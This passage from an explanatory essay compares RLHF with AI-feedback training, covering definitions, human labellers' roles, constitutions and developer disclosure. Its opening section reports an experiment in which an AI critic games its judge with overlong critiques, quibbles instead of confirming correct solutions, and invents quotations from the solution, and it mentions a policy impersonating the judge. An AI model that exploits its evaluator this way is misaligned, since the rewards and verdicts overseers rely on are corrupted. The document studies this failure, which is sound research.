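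The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, and accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak. The peak was slightly higher too:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with an opposing critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and verified rewards. This is a gain of only two points, and the estimate is based on three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic and one run with verified rewards. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more in practice than this gain, because developers who need an AI judge usually have no answer key and can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

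Some of the delay may simply come from the training setup. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. Both changes slow learning, including learning to fool the judge.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably lead to exploiting the judge by default.

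Even with the limits, the critic was not especially honest. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward by attacking them, and late in training it rarely confirmed one. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy with the weakened judge nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

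Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. That study used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve, and shortened the model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think the other team artificially weakened the model because its starting scores were high, and they consider their own harder problems a more realistic test. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains their results.

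The DeepMind results are good evidence that a fixed judge can become a worse source of reward as the policy improves, even if it judged well at the start. The results come from mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. On questions of taste or values, Kenton and colleagues expect judges to be worse at distinguishing sound reasoning from flattery or a merely plausible argument.

The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show whether RLHF would have done better. A reward model trained on human choices might not reward a solution for impersonating the judge, but it might still give high scores to confident mistakes. A fair test would train the same policy on the same problems once with each reward, use the same amount of optimisation, and check the answers independently.

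## Do these methods count as RLHF?

Many writers use "RLHF" to include RLAIF, and some use it for almost any training on preferences. But when we compare the errors in human and AI feedback, we treat RLHF and RLAIF as separate methods.

Self-refinement and fine-tuning on a model's own revisions are not RLHF under any common definition. RLAIF with a reward model counts as RLHF if the term means a training pipeline, but not if it means training on people's judgements. The second meaning seems more useful, because readers then know whose choices the reward model predicts.

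### Three definitions

RLAIF does not count as RLHF under the strict definition, which requires human labels to train the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to methods that collect people's evaluations of a model's outputs, fit a reward model to them and optimise the policy against that model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also leaves out RLAIF, because it covers only work in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective".

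The two surveys disagree about whether RLHF requires a reward model. Casper and colleagues include one in their definition. Kaufmann and colleagues also concentrate on reward models, but they accept that a policy can learn directly from human feedback, which they call "RLHF without reward learning". DPO on human labels therefore counts as RLHF for Kaufmann and colleagues but not for Casper and colleagues. The same is true of early systems in which a person watched an agent and rewarded it directly.

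Casper and colleagues also use the definition to help sort RLHF's problems. Better practice could solve some of them, but overcoming the "fundamental" ones would require a method that is no longer RLHF. One fundamental problem is that people can't evaluate difficult work well. By that rule, a developer who solved this problem by having a model evaluate the work would no longer be doing RLHF.

The meaning of "RLHF" has already widened once. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, to infer an objective from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues still used that name in the 2017 paper that researchers now cite as a founding work of RLHF. The term "RLHF" came later and at first meant the same thing, but it now often covers ratings, corrections and written comments as well. That change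 added new forms of human feedback, but the current disagreement is about whether the feedback has to come from people.

Under the pipeline definition, a method counts as RLHF if preferences train a reward and reinforcement learning then maximises it, whether the preferences come from humans or an AI. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an RLAIF pipeline that "closely mirrors RLHF" except for the source of the preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers RLAIF in a chapter on RLHF.

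Ji and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, call RLAIF an "extension to RLHF" and propose the wider term RLxF, where x stands for a blend of AI and humans. They use RLHAIF for work in which models help people to judge. For example, a model can split summarising a book into smaller tasks that people can check, or point out flaws that a reviewer missed. The best labels in the Skywork project would fit this description, because people produced them with the help of search engines and AI assistants.

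The loosest definition of RLHF covers preference-based training in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups RLAIF, Constitutional AI and DPO under the heading "RLHF beyond PPO", although DPO involves no reinforcement learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now use software frameworks named after RLHF for many other kinds of training. The paper itself uses the umbrella term "RL-style reasoning post-training" instead.

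Lambert's textbook uses the term in all three senses. It introduces RLHF as a process that collects human preference data and trains a reward model on it. The chapter on AI feedback includes such feedback in the RLHF process and says that, once a model has made the comparisons for Constitutional AI, "RLHF proceeds as normal with synthetic data". An appendix describes an answer from a model trained with DPO as "post-RLHF". This is unlikely to confuse a specialist, but a newcomer could easily conclude that people had labelled the data in every case.

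Bai and colleagues, who introduced RLAIF, distinguished it from RLHF. They write that Constitutional AI "partially replaces" RLHF and that its second stage "mimics RLHF". In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical paper about the people who label training data, Coyne (2026) also calls RLAIF "distinct from RLHF and DPO". Coyne's analysis does extend to DPO on human preferences, because people still supply the judgements and the source of the labels matters more to the analysis than the algorithm.

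### Applying the definitions

Three tests separate most of the methods: whether the method changes the model's weights, whether it maximises a reward, and whether its training uses people's comparisons, scores or criticisms of the answers. In the table, writing a principle or a prompt does not pass the third test.

| Method | Changes weights? | Maximises a reward? | People judge the answers? | Counts as RLHF under |
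|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three definitions |
| Self-Refine | No | No | No | None |
| Critique-and-revision training | Yes | No, it imitates | No | None |
| Constitutional AI's hybrid reward | Yes | Yes | For helpfulness, not for harm | Pipeline and loose; strict in part |
| RLAIF with a reward model | Yes | Yes | No | Pipeline and loose |
| Direct RLAIF | Yes | Yes | No | Loose, if a score counts as a preference |
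| DPO on AI labels | Yes | Implicitly | No | Loose |
| DPO on human labels | Yes | Implicitly | Yes | Loose; strict for Kaufmann and colleagues |

Critique-and-revision training doesn't meet even the loose definition because its data contains only answers to imitate, not preferences. A developer could make it qualify with a small change, by pairing each revised answer with the original, marking the revision as preferred and training on the pairs with DPO. The labels would be based on the assumption that revising had improved the answer.

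The pipeline definition gives an odd result for direct RLAIF. Suppose two developers use the same model to judge answers. One trains a reward model on its comparisons, and the other uses its scores directly as the reward. By this definition, only the first is doing RLHF, because only the first has a reward trained on preferences. Yet both policies are trained on the same model's judgments. Adding a reward model affects compute and some kinds of error, but it seems a poor reason to call one method human feedback and not the other.

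Constitutional AI as a whole doesn't fit any single row. It is probably clearest to describe it as a supervised stage that is neither RLHF nor RLAIF, followed by RLHF for helpfulness and RLAIF for harmlessness.

### Is AI feedback human feedback at one remove?

Only the third test separates RLHF from RLAIF, and it is open to challenge because people also shape an AI labeller's judgments. Casper and colleagues write that AI feedback "still fundamentally depends on humans", since people produced the text the labeller was trained on and control its prompts and how training uses its output.

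Human judgment also enters these methods in other ways. Developers write the principles and the worked examples, and they may choose the labelling prompt by how well its labels agree with human ones, as Lee and colleagues did. Many of the models used as labellers have been trained with RLHF. People often write the example answers for the supervised stage, choose which version of the policy to keep, and write the benchmarks that test it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the change to AI feedback as a move in human oversight from labelling individual examples to defining general rules.

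RLHF also uses human feedback indirectly. Bai and colleagues point out that its reward already comes from an AI model, the reward model, rather than from a person watching the policy. In both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, people express a standard, one model learns to apply it, and another is trained on the resulting rewards.

People can respond to the policy's answers even in RLAIF. When Bai and colleagues saw policies becoming preachy, they rewrote some of the principles, which is human feedback in the ordinary sense. This complicates a contrast that Kaufmann and colleagues draw between RLHF, where people define and keep refining the objective, and ordinary reinforcement learning, where a designer specifies it in advance. A constitution resembles an advance specification written in English instead of code, but revising it after reading the results makes the process more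 like RLHF.

This argument would count too many other methods as RLHF. People wrote most of the text that early language models learned from, so pretraining on it would be human feedback. RLVR would qualify because people write the test cases, and Self-Refine because people write its prompts. The term would no longer distinguish RLHF from almost any other way of training a language model. Casper and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They suggest that a method like Constitutional AI could derive a reward from written directions, "bypassing the need for feedback on examples".

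A better way to separate these methods is by whose choices the reward estimates. In RLAIF, more labels bring the reward model closer to the AI labeller's choices, even on pairs where people would choose differently. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people and models disagreed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. When they disagreed, the human influence on the model's training and prompt had not been enough to produce the answer that people gave.

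This distinction also helps classify methods whose AI labeller was itself trained with RLHF. In Constitutional AI, the step-by-step labeller judged harm, but the human comparisons used to train it were about helpfulness.

If a developer fine-tunes a labeller on human comparisons of harm and then has it label more pairs, its labels estimate human choices about harm. The labeller is in effect a reward model, and the whole process is RLHF with an extra step. Choosing the labeller's prompt by how well the resulting labels match human ones is a much weaker version of the same thing. The boundary is therefore gradual, and a developer can show where a method falls by reporting how many human comparisons shaped the reward and what question people were asked.

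Casper and colleagues note that people who label preference data increasingly pass the work on to chatbots. A dataset of "human" preferences may therefore contain labels that came from an AI without anyone recording it, and training on that dataset would be called RLHF even though some of the feedback wasn't human.

### What human labellers contribute

The importance of replacing human labellers with a model depends on what the labellers were there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Labellers can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not the developer agrees with it.

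InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI tested how often prospective labellers agreed with its researchers and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Labellers could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In this role, a labeller's disagreement with the designers counts as a mistake, and the designers are free to overrule the labeller.

A model can take over most of this work. The designers can check its judgments against their own, as they would with a contractor's, and rewrite the prompt when the model gets them wrong. But an AI labeller normally judges every pair without asking what the designers meant. It may also fill gaps in its instructions with preferences from pretraining, which the designers did not choose and may not notice.

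The evidence role comes in two forms. Some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a medical dose is correct. Coyne thinks that labellers for these questions need relevant expertise, and that a model more accurate than the available people would provide better evidence. But relying on one model loses independence, because its judgments tend to share the same mistakes.

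Other questions are about what a community believes, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. A representative group of labellers can provide evidence on these questions simply because they belong to the community. A model can only predict their answers, and somebody has to check its predictions against real people's answers. Opinions may also have changed since the model's training data ended.

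The two kinds of evidence need different labels. Coyne thinks a yes or no is usually enough for a question of fact, because disagreement suggests that somebody is wrong. For a question about a community, the disagreement is part of the answer. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, the label should be 30%, because a majority label of "not offensive" would discard what the developer wanted to know. A soft label of 30% from an AI labeller would normally reflect the model's own uncertainty rather than the share of people offended.

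Authority is harder to transfer. Coyne argues that a single labeller has no authority over how a system should behave, but that a random or representative group could act as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agreed to be bound by it. Jury learning is one example. It models each labeller separately and has the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions.

A model can't hold this kind of authority because it isn't a member of the public and doesn't represent anyone. Even perfect predictions would not give it that authority, just as a poll that forecasts an election exactly doesn't elect anyone.

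But much of RLHF never gave its labellers this authority. Coyne argues that selecting labellers for agreement with the designers, or overriding them when they disagree, removes the independence that authority requires. Replacing InstructGPT's contractors with a model would therefore not have reduced the public's say over the system, because the contractors had not been exercising any on the public's behalf. This weakens the common argument for preferring human labels because they make a model's training more democratic. They do so only if the developer chooses labellers and treats their answers in ways that preserve their independence.

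### Constitutions and who writes them

Coyne describes the designers' choice of principles in Constitutional AI as extension, since specific principles encode what the designers want. The model draws on its pretraining to decide what the words mean in a particular case, which makes its verdict a kind of evidence. In ordinary RLHF, it would usually be incoherent to ask one labeller both to imitate the designers and to judge independently. Constitutional AI may avoid this conflict by dividing the two jobs between the designers and the model.

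This depends on how specific the principles are. Coyne contrasts them with the vague instructions used in most RLHF, such as to avoid harm. But some of the original principles were hardly more specific. One was to choose what a wise and ethical person would say, which leaves nearly everything to the labeller's judgment.

In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, the constitution is written by an outside group chosen to be representative or legitimate in some other way. The AI labeller then applies that group's judgement instead of the designers'. This restores some of the authority that RLAIF would otherwise lose, and could give the public more influence than it has in ordinary RLHF.

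However, it gives people a say over the rules but not over how the model applies them. Coyne thinks the public should help decide whether a model takes a position on who won the 2020 US presidential election or declines to answer. If a representative group adopts the principle that a model should be fair to all sides, the AI labeller still has to decide which of those two responses is fairer, and the group may never learn what the labeller decided. A developer could reduce the problem by showing the group a sample of the labeller's verdicts and letting it amend the principle.

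The way training combines the principles also matters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) suggests that "we can view the principles as the voters", because each one can judge the same pair of answers and they may disagree, as when one answer is both more helpful and more harmful than the other. On this view, whoever writes the list of principles also decides how many votes each concern gets.

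Suppose the labeller compares the evasive answer with the reasoned refusal from the earlier example. It gives each a 50% preference under a principle about harm, but gives the refusal a 90% preference under a principle about thoughtfulness. If training uses the two principles equally often, the average preference for the refusal is 70%, for a reward gap of 0.85. If the list instead contains three versions of the harm principle and one about thoughtfulness, the average falls to 60% and the gap to 0.41. With β = 0.25, training would multiply the odds of a refusal against an evasive answer by about 30 with the first list and about 5 with the second.

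Nobody has changed their mind about either concern, yet the second list produces a more evasive model. Many of the principles in Constitutional AI overlap, so this could easily happen in practice. A group that votes on principles one at a time could adopt such a list without meaning to.

Coyne also mentions Inverse Constitutional AI, which works in the other direction. People label particular answers, and a model extracts principles that summarise their choices. These written principles make the choices easier to inspect. That addresses Bai and colleagues' complaint that nobody can understand the combined effect of the tens of thousands of labels used in RLHF, even when a developer publishes them.

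Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different qualities, with labellers in the role that suits each one. The hybrid methods described earlier send the difficult pairs to people, but Coyne's recommendation suggests dividing the labels by type of question instead. A developer might give a model many questions of style and fact, however difficult, and reserve contested political questions for representative groups of people, even when a model could easily predict the answer.

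### How developers describe their training

Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its training as based on labellers' independent judgement while keeping control of the outcome. This makes the company seem less responsible for any harm. Using "RLHF" loosely can mislead in a similar way, because readers may assume that people compared the model's answers when another model did.

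Recent company documents often leave this unclear. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.7 to be an effective assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, and that the model's training data included synthetic data from other models. It doesn't say who or what judged particular answers against those values.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the kinds of text in Claude Opus 5's training data. Training on preferences through reinforcement learning fits the pipeline definition. It would meet the strict definition only if people had supplied the preferences, and their source isn't given. The model's system card has a section on crowd workers, so people evidently still play some part.

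In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that the model's data included material from users, human trainers and researchers, and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Both statements could be true whether the reward came from human preferences, an AI judge or a program that checks answers. Most likely the reward came from some combination of these, as in Moonshot's more detailed account of Kimi K2.

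According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Lambert also says that many new teams that take up RLHF use no human data, relying instead on AI feedback or existing reward models.

Casper and colleagues want developers to disclose how they selected and trained their human evaluators and how they chose the examples for evaluation. The equivalent for AI feedback would be to name the labelling model and disclose its prompt and principles. Developers who use both human and AI labels could also report what share of the preference pairs people labelled, and on which questions. Readers would learn more about a model from these details than from whether its developer calls the training RLHF.
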